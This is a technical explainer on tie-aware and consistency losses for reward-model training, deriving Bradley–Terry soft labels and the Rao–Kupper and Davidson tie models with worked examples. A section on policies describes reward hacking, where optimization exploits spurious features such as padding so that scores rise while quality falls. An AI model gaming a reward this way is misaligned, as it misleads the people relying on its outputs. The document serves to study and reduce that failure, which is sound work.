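# Tie-aware and consistency losses for training reward models on equivalent responses

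## How reward models learn from comparisons, and what counts as an equivalent pair

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number that represents the response's quality. Developers use reward models to pick the best of several outputs from a language model, and to train language models further after their initial training on text. They train the reward model on comparisons, in which a person or another language model reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Because these comparisons always have a winner, they don't show how to score two equally good responses, and in practice a reward model often gives an answer and its paraphrase quite different scores. Tie-aware losses and consistency losses change the training objective to bring the scores of equally good responses closer together.

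Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with a linear layer that outputs one number, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes; sizes range from about 350 million to 70 billion parameters. In a typical training example from Lambert's *Lecture 2*, the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response explains Rayleigh scattering, the other attributes the colour to light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff", and the annotator picks the first. Two responses to the same prompt, with a label marking one as better, form a strict pair. The label is only relative. Both responses may be wrong, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but the reward model can still learn from one being less wrong.

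### The Bradley–Terry loss

The standard training objective rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Their model gives every item a positive strength p, and item 1 beats item 2 with probability p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). A neural network can output negative numbers, so write each strength as the exponential of a score, p = exp(r). Dividing top and bottom by exp(r₁) leaves an expression in one variable, the score difference Δ, which is the reward model's score for the first response minus its score for the second:

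P(first response wins) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)) = σ(Δ)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and crosses 1/2 at Δ = 0. Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' choices most probable. Taking the logarithm and flipping the sign turns this into something to minimize, and for a strict pair with the winner placed first, the Bradley–Terry loss is

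−log σ(Δ) = log(1 + exp(−Δ))

If the winner scores 2 points higher, the model predicts its win with probability 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. The loss rises to 0.69 if the scores are equal and 2.13 if the winner scores 2 points lower. The slope of the loss is −(1 − σ(Δ)), where Δ is the winner's score minus the loser's, so training changes the scores a lot for a pair in the wrong order and very little for a pair already far apart in the right order. The slope never reaches zero, so widening the gap in the winner's favor always lowers the loss on a strict pair.

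The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) make the point more generally in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. Shifting the scores by any function of the prompt leaves the likelihood of the data unchanged, so comparisons can determine the differences between responses to one prompt but never their absolute scores. A score of 3.1 therefore means little by itself, and the model can represent two responses as equally good only by setting Δ = 0.

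The model has no outcome for "equally good", because its two win probabilities add up to one. At Δ = 0, it gives each response a 50% chance of winning, which is different from predicting that the annotator will call the pair a tie. At any other value of Δ, however small, it gives one response a higher chance of winning.

Developers have mostly kept ties out of their preference data. Some early work collected preferences on an 8-point scale, which has no midpoint, and then reduced the answers to binary labels. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that the Llama 3 team discarded pairs with similar responses and that the Qwen2 team paired only the most and least preferred of several samples. They also quote the statisticians Rao and Kupper, who objected in 1967 that a model without ties "is not making full use of the information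 contained in the no-preference class". Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that roughly 30–40% of comparisons end in a draw on arena-style platforms, where users compare answers from two anonymous language models.

Training only on pairs with a winner does not teach a reward model to give equally good responses equal scores. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined pairs that most annotators had called a tie. On those pairs, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, then a leading open reward model, gave its higher-scoring response an average win probability of 0.76, against 0.84 on pairs with an agreed winner. Because this measure always uses the higher-scoring response, it can't fall below 0.5, and some excess is unavoidable. Even so, converting the averages back to score differences gives about 1.15 for agreed ties, roughly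 two thirds of the 1.66 for agreed wins.

### What the scores do to a policy

The policy is the language model whose outputs developers select or train with the reward model's scores. The simplest use is best-of-n, which samples n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Rejection sampling also fine-tunes the policy on those top-scoring responses. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses and each update makes high-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Training maximizes the expected score minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the original model's.

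Much of the research on ties uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO defines an implicit reward as β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the original model's. It puts the difference between two implicit rewards into the same Bradley–Terry loss, so the algebra of Δ stays the same.

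Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a hard yolk. One response reads "About ten minutes, then put it in cold water." Another gives the same instructions, but opens by calling eggs a versatile and nutritious food and closes by wishing the reader a lovely breakfast. Whether the time is right is a quality feature, a property that determines how good the response is. Length is a spurious feature here, because it correlates with preference labels in the training data but does not make the response better. Quality features are also called "core" or, in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026), "causal". That paper makes the distinction precise with an invariance assumption, which holds that human preferences stay the same when the spurious features change and the causal ones are held fixed. This is an idealization, and Moya and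 colleagues acknowledge that real annotators may favour longer or more formal responses with the same content.

Reward models learn to favor length because thorough answers tend to be both longer and better. A model that scores longer answers slightly higher predicts the labels more accurately, which lowers its loss. The data contain few examples that would correct this. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar observe that complete answers usually need some elaboration, so few of them are also succinct.

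Suppose the policy already answers the egg prompt correctly in fifteen samples out of sixteen. Best-of-16 then compares fifteen responses with much the same quality features, so the differences in their scores are mostly spurious. If the reward model rewards length, the most padded answer is selected. Even a small error can decide the selection if it is the largest difference left. Drawing more samples makes this worse because the pool will contain more extreme padding. Reinforcement learning repeats the selection thousands of times, and each round starts from a policy that already pads more than the last. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) warn of this route to reward hacking in *reWordBench*, where scores rise while quality falls.

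Arbitrary gaps between the scores of equally correct answers do damage even when no obvious bias, such as length, causes them. If a reward model happens to score "red" well above "green" as an answer to "Name a color of the rainbow", enough optimization will produce a policy that says "red". *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes this prompt among 102 that have several correct answers. Part of the score on these prompts depends on whether the margin between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues reason that training should push a policy more strongly towards correct answers than towards a narrower range of them.

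### What a tie label can mean

A tie pair is two responses to the same prompt that an annotator has labeled equally good. Annotators use this label in several situations, which have different consequences for the reward model's scores.

"Red" and "green" are a clear case of equivalence because they are equal in quality, which is enough to make zero the right difference between their scores. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, define a tie more narrowly, as two responses with identical core features and different spurious ones. They require the spurious difference because training on a pair changes nothing if the policy already gives both responses the same implicit reward.

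An annotator may also declare a tie because the difference is too small to notice. Rao and Kupper's model of ties assumes that judges have a threshold of perception and report "no preference" when the difference falls below it. Such a label means that the true difference is small, not that it is zero. If each of twenty drafts of a letter is imperceptibly better than the one before, every neighbouring pair is a tie. Training that forces all those neighbours to equal scores also gives the first and twentieth drafts the same score, though anyone could tell those two apart. Requiring annotators to pick a winner is risky too. The companion post to the 2026 analysis of spurious learning, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, argues that spurious features are especially likely to corrupt judgments between near-equals. Treating a near-tie as a tie may well be a smaller mistake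 than forcing a choice.

When annotators disagree, their combined votes can look like a tie. If two annotators prefer the long answer and two prefer the short one, the win rate is one half, and the Bradley–Terry model fits it with Δ = 0, as it would for equivalent answers such as "red" and "green", even though none of the four thinks the responses are equal. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and in 24% of those in HelpSteer2, which has three to five. More than three quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt. For example, when asked whether gold or silver makes the better gift necklace, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and annotators split over which they preferred. Zhang and colleagues consider it reasonable to give such responses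 equal scores or to give one a small advantage, but they prefer a reward model that outputs a distribution, which keeps the spread of opinion visible. If the model outputs a single number instead, choosing Δ = 0 is a policy decision about whose taste counts, which may be fair but does not follow from the data.

Some pairs of responses may not be comparable at all. Philosophers call two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equal either. The usual check is the small-improvement test, which Wang (2025) sets out in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*. For example, a reader might have no preference between two replies to someone with a flawed business plan, one gentle and encouraging, the other blunt and complete. If the replies were equal, the reader would prefer a slightly improved version of the gentle reply to the blunt one. If the reader still has no preference, the original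 replies were not equal. A single score cannot represent this, because any two scores are either equal or one is higher. Data collection also hides the problem. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that annotators generally have to state a preference and cannot report that two responses are incomparable. Wang doubts that adding this option would help much, since few annotators could reliably tell incomparability from indifference or uncertainty.

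Two responses clearly deserve equal scores only when they are equally good, and a tie label alone doesn't show whether they are. Arena data provide some indirect evidence. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of the queries in 3,000 comparisons. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest queries and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones, while the closeness of the two models' overall ratings made almost no difference. This is consistent with both models often answering easy factual questions correctly, which would make their responses equally good. However, the ratios are modest, and many draws fall on other queries.

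### Same meaning and same quality

Tie labels are ambiguous, but paraphrasing a response is not a reliable way to create equally good pairs, because responses with the same meaning can differ in quality. Responses with different meanings can also be equally good, such as "red" and "green" when a user asks for any color. Suppose a patient asks about a painkiller and reads, "Take one tablet every six hours, and no more than four in a day." A paraphrase might be, "Administration of a single tablet at six-hourly intervals is permissible, a daily total in excess of four being contraindicated." The paraphrase keeps every fact and would serve a pharmacist just as well, but it is a worse answer for the patient because it is harder to understand, so a reward model should score it lower.

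When Wu and colleagues built their benchmark of rewritten inputs, they had to account for the fact that a rewrite can lower a response's quality without changing its meaning or function. Wrapping a response in quotation marks preserves its meaning but arguably worsens its style. Minified Python code, with short variable names and no unnecessary whitespace, runs exactly as before but is harder to read. So they mostly applied the same change to both responses of a strict pair and checked whether the better one still scored higher. This works for a benchmark, but it doesn't solve the problem for a training loss that pulls a response and its own rewrite to the same score, because that loss is only appropriate if the rewrite doesn't lower quality.

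Whether a feature is spurious can also depend on the prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, whose best level differs between a summary and a piece of creative writing. The egg answers are also a less clear example of equivalence than they first seemed. The padding is a small nuisance for someone standing at the stove, so a strict label in favour of the short answer would be defensible, and a tie label is a cautious approximation to that strict label.

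There are three ways to train on a pair that deserves equal scores. Balanced labels keep the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and label each response the winner half the time. The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models extend the Bradley–Terry model to include a tie as a third possible outcome. A consistency penalty is a separate loss term that grows with the score difference between a response and its equivalent rewrite.

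## Ties as balanced labels in the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss

With balanced labels, each response in a tie pair gets half a win. To put that into the Bradley–Terry loss, write the loss with a target t, the share of the win that goes to the first response:

−t log σ(Δ) − (1 − t) log σ(−Δ)

The label t is 1 if the first response won, 0 if the second won, and 1/2 if they tied. When t = 1, the second term disappears, leaving the usual −log σ(Δ).

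### The loss at a target of 1/2

With t = 1/2 the loss becomes

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

This simplifies. Multiplying the top and bottom of σ(Δ) by exp(Δ/2) turns it into exp(Δ/2) / (exp(Δ/2) + exp(−Δ/2)). The denominator equals 2 cosh(Δ/2), where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine, a symmetric U-shaped curve with its lowest value, 1, at zero. σ(−Δ) has the same denominator, with exp(−Δ/2) on top. The two numerators multiply to 1, so the two logarithms add up to −2 log(2 cosh(Δ/2)), and the loss on a tie pair is

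log(2 cosh(Δ/2))

The balanced-label loss has its minimum at Δ = 0, where it equals log 2, about 0.69. Its slope is ½ tanh(Δ/2) = σ(Δ) − ½, the predicted win probability minus the target. Near zero, the loss is close to the parabola log 2 + Δ²/8. As Δ grows, the loss approaches a line of slope ½, so at Δ = 4 the parabola gives 2.69 while the true loss is 2.02.

| Δ | Loss on a tie pair | Slope on a tie pair | Loss on a strict pair, first response the winner | Slope on that strict pair |
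|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | −0.500 |
| 1 | 0.813 | 0.231 | 0.313 | −0.269 |
| 4 | 2.018 | 0.482 | 0.018 | −0.018 |

At Δ = 0, a tie pair has zero gradient, while a strict pair has a gradient of magnitude ½. At Δ = 4, the strict pair's gradient is close to zero, while the tie pair pulls the scores together with a gradient close to its maximum of ½. This maximum also limits the damage from a wrong tie label, since the gradient is barely larger for a pair 40 points apart than for one 4 points apart.

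The loss on a tied pair pushes the higher score down and the lower score up equally strongly. A reward model that gives every response the same score also minimizes this loss, so the model has to learn the ordering from pairs with a strict preference.

The loss on a tie pair can't fall below 0.69, because the best possible prediction for a balanced label is 50–50. Adding ties to a dataset is therefore likely to raise the average training loss even if the reward model improves. If 30% of the pairs are ties, the average can't fall below 0.21.

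### What half a win assumes

The Bradley–Terry model has no tie outcome, so a target of 1/2 needs some justification. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) treat each annotator as a random draw from the population and require only that the label's expected value equal the share of people who prefer the first response. A single "same" label therefore doesn't imply that the responses are equal. Suppose 80% of people would prefer the first response. If 60% of annotators answer "better" (a label of 1) and 40% answer "same" (a label of 0.5), the average label is 0.8, and the total loss is lowest at a reward difference of Δ = log(0.8/0.2), about 1.39.

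The same reasoning applies to finer preference scales. Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. The natural target is then 0.75, and the loss is lowest when the scores differ by 1.10.

The assumption fails when annotators say "same" because a difference is too small to bother with. If 60% would pick the first response when forced, but everyone answers "same", the average label is 0.5 instead of 0.6. Training then pulls Δ to 0 instead of about 0.41. The error is modest for one pair, but it always shrinks real, small gaps. The Rao–Kupper model is designed for this case.

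### Soft, random and two-way labels

A target of 1/2 is called a soft label, but much training software accepts only a winner and a loser. There are two ways to express a tie in that format.

A tie can also be labeled by tossing a coin for the winner. The slope of the loss is then σ(Δ) − 1 if the first response wins the toss and σ(Δ) if the second wins. These average to σ(Δ) − ½, the slope of the soft label, but any single toss differs from that average by ½, whatever the value of Δ. When the scores are equal, the soft label gives zero slope, while the coin toss gives −½ or ½ and pushes the scores apart. At Δ = 1, the soft label gives a slope of 0.23 and the coin toss gives −0.27 or 0.73, so half the time the update widens the gap it is supposed to close.

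This noise mostly cancels over many ties. In a batch of 100 ties, the average error has a standard deviation of 0.05. The noise matters more when the developer tosses the coins once, before training, and then makes several passes over the data. The longer response might win 56 of 100 tosses by luck, and every pass would then push the model slightly toward favoring length. A large network may also memorize individual winners. Tossing the coins again on each pass avoids both problems.

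Liu, Pan and colleagues prove a general version of this comparison. Because the loss is linear in t, any two labeling schemes that are right on average have the same expected loss, so the choice between them wouldn't matter with unlimited data. With limited data, finer labels reduce the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit pure noise. Lower complexity gives a tighter guarantee on new data. They also trained reward models on exact preference probabilities and on five-level, three-level and binary labels. Finer labels gave higher accuracy on data both like and unlike the training set.

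Assigning a random winner to each tie remains attractive because it is easy to add. Moya and colleagues chose this method for their work on spurious features, where they treat ties as strict pairs in the standard DPO loss and leave the objective unchanged.

The other way is to include the pair twice, once with each response as the winner. The two losses sum to 2 log(2 cosh(Δ/2)), with slope tanh(Δ/2), so the pair counts double. If both copies land in the same batch, the label noise cancels exactly. If shuffling separates them, each copy's slope is off by ½, in opposite directions, and the errors cancel only roughly over a full pass because the scores change between the two updates.

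Two-way labels include each tie twice, once in each direction, which doubles the weight on ties. A dataset of 1,000 strict pairs and 1,000 ties becomes 3,000 examples, and the share of strict pairs drops from a half to a third. If results change after a switch from random to two-way labels, the larger weight on ties may be the only cause. Giving each copy of a tie a weight of ½ restores the soft loss.

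| Form | Expected slope | Error of a single update | Weight relative to a soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft label, t = 1/2 | ½ tanh(Δ/2) | none | 1 |
| Random winner | ½ tanh(Δ/2) | ½, in either direction | 1 |
| Both orders, same batch | tanh(Δ/2) | none | 2 |

### Why one side must not always win

A careless data format can remove this balance. Suppose a developer makes 200 tie pairs from short answers and padded rewrites, always lists the rewrite first, and uses software that treats the first entry as the winner. The loss on each pair is then −log σ(Δ), which always falls as the rewrite's score rises. This trains the reward model to prefer padding, using 200 pairs that annotators judged equal.

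Moya and colleagues state that balanced labels must satisfy one condition, which is that the winner's features minus the loser's features average to zero over the ties. Always labeling the same side as the winner breaks this condition whenever the two sides differ systematically, for instance if one side holds originals and the other paraphrases, or if each side comes from a different language model. If the order is arbitrary, always labeling the first response as the winner works like picking the winner at random, because an ordinary reward model scores each response separately and its scores don't depend on the order.

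A pairwise preference model reads both responses in one input and outputs the probability that response A is better, so it can learn that the response in position A tends to win. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained such a model in *RRM* and randomly flipped the order of the responses, together with their labels, to remove positional bias. For this type of model, the predicted log-odds replace Δ, and the algebra above still applies.

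### The relation to label smoothing

Label smoothing is a common technique in classification that replaces a target of 1 with something slightly lower, such as 0.9, to keep a model from becoming overconfident. Applied to a strict pair with target 1 − ε, the Bradley–Terry loss splits into two parts:

(1 − 2ε) × (strict loss) + 2ε × (tie loss)

Smoothing with ε = 0.1 thus treats every strict pair as 80% strict and 20% tie. The smoothed loss has a minimum at a finite reward gap, log(0.9/0.1) or about 2.2, whereas the unsmoothed loss keeps decreasing as the gap widens. At ε = 1/2, only the tie loss is left.

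Smoothing and tie labels have similar formulas but apply to different pairs. Smoothing applies to pairs where one response is better, so it limits score differences that reflect quality as well as spurious ones. A tie label applies only to pairs that someone has judged equal. Smoothing does little to help a developer who wants a reward model to ignore padding, because a padded winner still has a target of 0.9.

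### How developers have used ties, and thrown them away

Modern reward modeling has used balanced labels from the start. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from human judgments of video clips one or two seconds long. A judge could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or, as a separate option, say that they could not be compared. Equally good clips received a uniform label, half on each, which is the soft label in the loss above. They excluded incomparable pairs from the database.

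In some of their experiments, Christiano and colleagues replaced the human judges with a program that knew the true reward. In Atari games with rare rewards, two short clips often both earned zero reward, so the program labeled them a tie. Christiano and colleagues remark that ties are still quite informative for training the reward model, as long as they are not too common.

They also assumed that a judge answers at random 10% of the time. This changes the prediction from σ(Δ) to 0.9σ(Δ) + 0.05, which stays between 0.05 and 0.95, whereas label smoothing changes the target. On a strict pair, a wider gap in the winner's favor still always lowers the loss. On a tie pair, the minimum stays at Δ = 0, but the loss pulls widely separated scores together less strongly. At Δ = 4, its slope falls from 0.48 to about 0.11, because a random answer could now explain the tie label. Combining this correction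 with tie training therefore weakens the tie training most on the pairs with the largest gaps.

OpenAI carried the soft label over to language models. For *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) collected about 21,500 comparisons of long answers written with the help of a web browser, and asked raters whether one answer was better, worse or equally good overall. They trained the reward model on about 16,000 of these, treating ties as 50% labels. The evaluation also counted each tie as half a preference, including in the headline result that people preferred the best model's answers to human-written ones 56% of the time.

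Earlier work on Chatbot Arena's rankings of language models used the same arithmetic, adding half of the ties to each model's wins, as Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*. If model A beats model B 40 times, loses 30 times and ties 30 times, it gets 55 wins to B's 45, and the fitted score difference is log(55/45), or 0.20. Leaving out the ties would give log(40/30), or 0.29. The ties pull the two models' scores together, as they do for two responses.

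Developers who discard such judgments may also discard near-ties. Llama 3's annotators rated the preferred response "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better", a scale with no level for exact equality. According to Liu, Pan and colleagues, the developers merged the top two levels and discarded the other two. Liu, Xiong and colleagues report that the curators of their training collection, about 700,000 pairs from eight public datasets, deleted pairs with similar scores wherever scores were available. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes a recent example, a reward model for research hypotheses that was trained only on pairs in which scientists scored one hypothesis above the other.

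The curators delete similar pairs because such pairs are more likely to carry the wrong label. This is a fair argument against forcing a winner. If 55% of people would prefer one response, a single hard label is wrong 45% of the time. But a target of 1/2 also addresses this problem, since it is off by only 0.05, and it keeps the information that the scores should be close, which deletion removes from the training data.

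Chen and colleagues, however, found that adding ties to ordinary DPO made translation and summarization worse. The original DPO loss needs a winner for every pair, so their result is a reason not to train on ties with a loss built for clear preferences. It doesn't show how a soft label would have performed.

### The tie term in Crome

Some recent methods create artificial ties. Liu, Xiong and colleagues paired a prompt with two responses written for other prompts and gave these pairs a target probability of 0.5. To save computation, they took a random half of their artificial pairs and kept only those on which an earlier model's prediction missed the target by at least 0.2. For a tie, that means a predicted probability outside the range 0.3 to 0.7, or a score difference of more than about 0.85. Since the slope of the tie loss is the predicted probability minus ½, the filter removes the ties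 for which the earlier model's slope is smaller than 0.2 in absolute value.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, built on this work with a method called Crome, which also makes ties by attaching pairs of answers to an unrelated question. Crome adds the balanced-label loss to the strict loss with a constraint weight λ:

L = −Σ log σ(Δ) + λ Σ log(2 cosh(Δ/2))

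The first sum is over strict pairs, with the winner listed first, and the second is over tie pairs. All reported experiments use λ = 1.

The equation printed in the paper gives the tie term the opposite sign. It subtracts λ times a sum whose terms already begin with −½, so the two minus signs cancel. The tie term becomes −λ log(2 cosh(Δ/2)), which has its maximum at Δ = 0 and falls without limit as the score gap grows. Training on it would push the scores of equivalent answers further apart. The error appears in both the 2025 version and the version published at ICLR 2026. It is almost certainly a misprint, because the accompanying text says the term should bring Δ close to 0, and a table in both versions lists a target of about 0.5 for ties. Anyone implementing Crome from the paper should use the form above.

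The equation sums over all pairs instead of averaging ties and strict pairs separately, so λ = 1 gives each tie the same weight as each strict pair. The overall pull towards equal scores therefore grows with the number of ties in the dataset, and doubling that number has the same effect as raising λ from 1 to 2.

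## The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models of ties

Balanced labels let the Bradley–Terry model train on ties, but it still can't predict them. Two older extensions of the model each add a tie as a third outcome, along with one parameter that sets how common ties are. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published one in 1967, and Roger Davidson the other in 1970. A reward model trained with either extension still gives every response a single score, and the developer can discard the tie parameter after training.

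### Rao and Kupper's threshold

Imagine a judge who senses the score difference Δ imperfectly, as Δ plus some random noise. If the noise follows a logistic distribution and the judge picks the first response whenever the sensed difference is above zero, the first response wins with probability σ(Δ), which is the Bradley–Terry model. Rao and Kupper's judge is more cautious and names a winner only when the sensed difference exceeds a threshold η in one direction or the other:

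P(first response wins) = σ(Δ − η)

P(second response wins) = σ(−Δ − η)

Anything in between is a tie. To find its probability, write a = exp(Δ) and θ = exp(η), which was Rao and Kupper's original parameter. The two win probabilities become a / (a + θ) and 1 / (1 + θa). Subtracting both from 1 leaves (θ² − 1)a divided by the product of the two denominators, so

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) σ(Δ − η) σ(−Δ − η)

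At θ = 1, the threshold η is zero, ties have probability zero, and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. For larger θ, a response needs a lead of η to win half the time.

### Davidson and Luce's choice axiom

Davidson was concerned instead with Luce's choice axiom, a rule about choices among several options that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. It implies that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is available. If diners order fish twice as often as pasta, they should still do so after the kitchen adds soup to the menu, even though both dishes lose some customers. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies this rule. Its odds are the ratio of the two strengths, p₁/p₂, which equals exp(Δ).

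A tie is like the soup. It takes some probability from both responses, but the axiom requires the odds of a win against a loss to remain exp(Δ). Davidson achieved this by making the weight of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two strengths:

win : tie : loss = p₁ : ν√(p₁p₂) : p₂

The geometric mean makes ties rarer as the strengths move apart. An arithmetic mean would also preserve the odds, but then a brilliant response and a terrible one would tie as often as two equal ones. Dividing all three weights by √(p₁p₂) turns them into exp(Δ/2), ν and exp(−Δ/2), which add up to 2 cosh(Δ/2) + ν. Hence

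P(first response wins) = exp(Δ/2) / (2 cosh(Δ/2) + ν)

P(tie) = ν / (2 cosh(Δ/2) + ν)

At ν = 0, this is the Bradley–Terry model again.

When ν = 2, Davidson's model is equivalent to having two judges compare the responses independently, each following the Bradley–Terry model with half the score difference, and calling the result a tie whenever they disagree. Both judges pick the first response with probability σ(Δ/2)², which is exactly Davidson's win probability. Ties can therefore occur without either judge finding the responses equal.

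### A worked example

The Rao–Kupper model with θ = 3 and the Davidson model with ν = 2 both give two equally scored responses a 50% chance of a tie and each response a 25% chance of winning. Their predictions diverge as the score difference grows.

| Δ | Rao–Kupper: win / tie / loss | Odds of win to loss | Davidson: win / tie / loss | Odds of win to loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 / 0.50 / 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 / 0.50 / 0.25 | 1 |
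| 1 | 0.48 / 0.42 / 0.11 | 4.4 | 0.39 / 0.47 / 0.14 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.71 / 0.25 / 0.04 | 16.5 | 0.53 / 0.39 / 0.07 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 0.95 / 0.05 / 0.01 | 156 | 0.78 / 0.21 / 0.01 | 54.6 |

Davidson's odds are exp(Δ) in every row, or about 7.4 at Δ = 2. The Rao–Kupper odds are (1 + θ exp(Δ)) / (1 + θ exp(−Δ)), which equals exp(Δ) for every Δ only when θ = 1. The threshold makes upsets especially rare because the noise must overcome the better response's lead and also put the worse response ahead by more than η.

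The other large difference is how quickly the tie probability falls as Δ grows. For large Δ, it shrinks in proportion to exp(−Δ) in the Rao–Kupper model, but only in proportion to exp(−Δ/2) in Davidson's. At Δ = 4, Davidson's model still gives a tie a probability of about one in five. That seems too high if ties mean "I can't see a difference", but more plausible if they come from split opinions.

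### The losses on ties and on strict pairs

The loss on any label is minus the logarithm of its predicted probability. For a Rao–Kupper tie this gives

−log σ(Δ − η) − log σ(−Δ − η) − log(θ² − 1)

The first two terms are Bradley–Terry losses with an offset. One falls as the first response's lead grows towards η and beyond, and the other does the same for the second response. Both responses can't lead at once, and the sum of the two terms is smallest at Δ = 0. If η is large, the sum is almost flat for differences well inside the threshold, because the judge assumed in the model would hardly notice them.

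For a Davidson tie the loss is

log(2 cosh(Δ/2) + ν) − log ν

Its minimum is also at Δ = 0. The last term in each formula does not depend on the scores, so it does not affect them when the developer fixes the tie parameter.

Leaving those constants out, both losses turn into balanced labels as the tie parameter vanishes. Davidson's becomes log(2 cosh(Δ/2)) as ν goes to 0, which is the loss for a soft label of 1/2. The Rao–Kupper loss becomes 2 log(2 cosh(Δ/2)) as η goes to 0. This is twice as large, and matches the form of balanced labels that includes each tie in both orders. (The constants themselves grow without limit, because a model that gives ties almost no probability finds every tie very surprising.)

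A developer who switches from balanced labels to either model also changes the loss on strict pairs. With the winner listed first, these losses are

Rao–Kupper: log(1 + exp(η − Δ))

Davidson: log(1 + exp(−Δ) + ν exp(−Δ/2))

Both models assign some probability to a tie, so on strict pairs training keeps pushing the scores apart for longer than it does under Bradley–Terry. At Δ = 2 the Bradley–Terry loss has a slope of −0.12, while the Rao–Kupper loss with θ = 3 has a slope of −0.29 and the Davidson loss with ν = 2 has a slope of −0.27. This happens even if the dataset contains no ties. On strict pairs, the Rao–Kupper loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with a fixed margin, which is itself a known variant of DPO. An experiment that compares a tie model with plain Bradley–Terry training therefore changes both the treatment of ties and the loss on strict pairs, and a gain might come from the margin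 on strict pairs.

### Half a win or a whole one

Statisticians sometimes describe Davidson's method as counting a tie as half a win. This is correct with one condition. Set t to 1 for a win by the first response, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. All three Davidson losses then fit one formula, apart from the constant −log ν on ties:

log(2 cosh(Δ/2) + ν) − (t − ½)Δ

The labels enter only through t, so if ν and the number of times each pair is compared are fixed, the fitted scores depend on the data only through wins plus half of the ties. If the developer also estimates ν, the total number of ties matters too, because the best ν makes the expected number of ties equal the observed number.

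With ν fixed in Davidson's model, two annotators who both declare a tie have exactly the same effect on the scores as two who pick opposite winners. Although the model has a separate outcome for ties, its scores are the same whether annotators agree that two responses are equal or split evenly over which is better. Balanced labels have the same limitation.

The Rao–Kupper model instead counts a tie as one whole win for each response, because its tie loss is the loss for a win by the first response plus the loss for a win by the second.

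These rules can give different scores for the same data, such as the earlier record of 40 wins, 30 losses and 30 ties.

| Method | Estimated Δ |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, ties as balanced labels | 0.20 |
| Rao–Kupper, θ estimated (1.87) | 0.22 |
| Bradley–Terry, ties discarded | 0.29 |
| Davidson, ν estimated (0.87) | 0.29 |
| Davidson, ν fixed at 2 | 0.40 |

Davidson's estimate of Δ with a free ν is the same as the estimate without ties. With only one pair, ν fits the tie rate exactly, and the odds of 40 to 30 determine Δ. In reward-model training, thousands of pairs share one ν, so a tie on a particular pair pulls its scores together. The last row shows that a fixed ν also stretches the scale. A larger ν weakens the effect of a given score difference, so the model needs a bigger difference to fit the same results.

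Both models can fit these 100 outcomes exactly when their parameters are free, so a single pair can't show which is right. Telling them apart takes many pairs with different gaps in quality, because the two models predict different rates at which ties disappear as the gap grows. Arena data give some reason to doubt both. Both assume that ties become rarer as the score difference grows, but Tang and colleagues found that language models with similar overall ratings drew about as often as those with very different ratings. Those ratings are averages over many prompts, so two language models of unequal quality may still write equally good answers to an easy question. Even so, a single tie parameter for every prompt leaves out the prompt's difficulty and subjectivity, which did predict draws.

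### Choosing the tie parameter

When human annotators can declare ties, the tie parameter is estimated from their labels and describes how readily they call two responses equal. At Δ = 0, the Rao–Kupper model predicts that a share (θ − 1) / (θ + 1) of comparisons will be ties, and the Davidson model predicts ν / (2 + ν).

This interpretation does not hold for synthetic ties. Adding one paraphrase pair for every strict pair makes half of the dataset ties, and adding three makes three quarters of it ties. If all the scores were about equal, those shares would correspond to ν = 2 and ν = 6. The estimate would reflect only how many paraphrases the developer generated, because the annotators' behavior is the same in both cases.

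Estimating the parameter during training can also fail to converge. Suppose a flexible reward model learns to give every synthetic tie a score difference of zero and every strict pair a large one. Raising ν makes the ties more probable, and widening the strict gaps restores the probability of the wins. Training can repeat both steps forever, so the loss keeps falling while ν and the scores grow without limit. The same thing happens with η. Fixing the parameter as a hyperparameter, like the learning rate, is safer.

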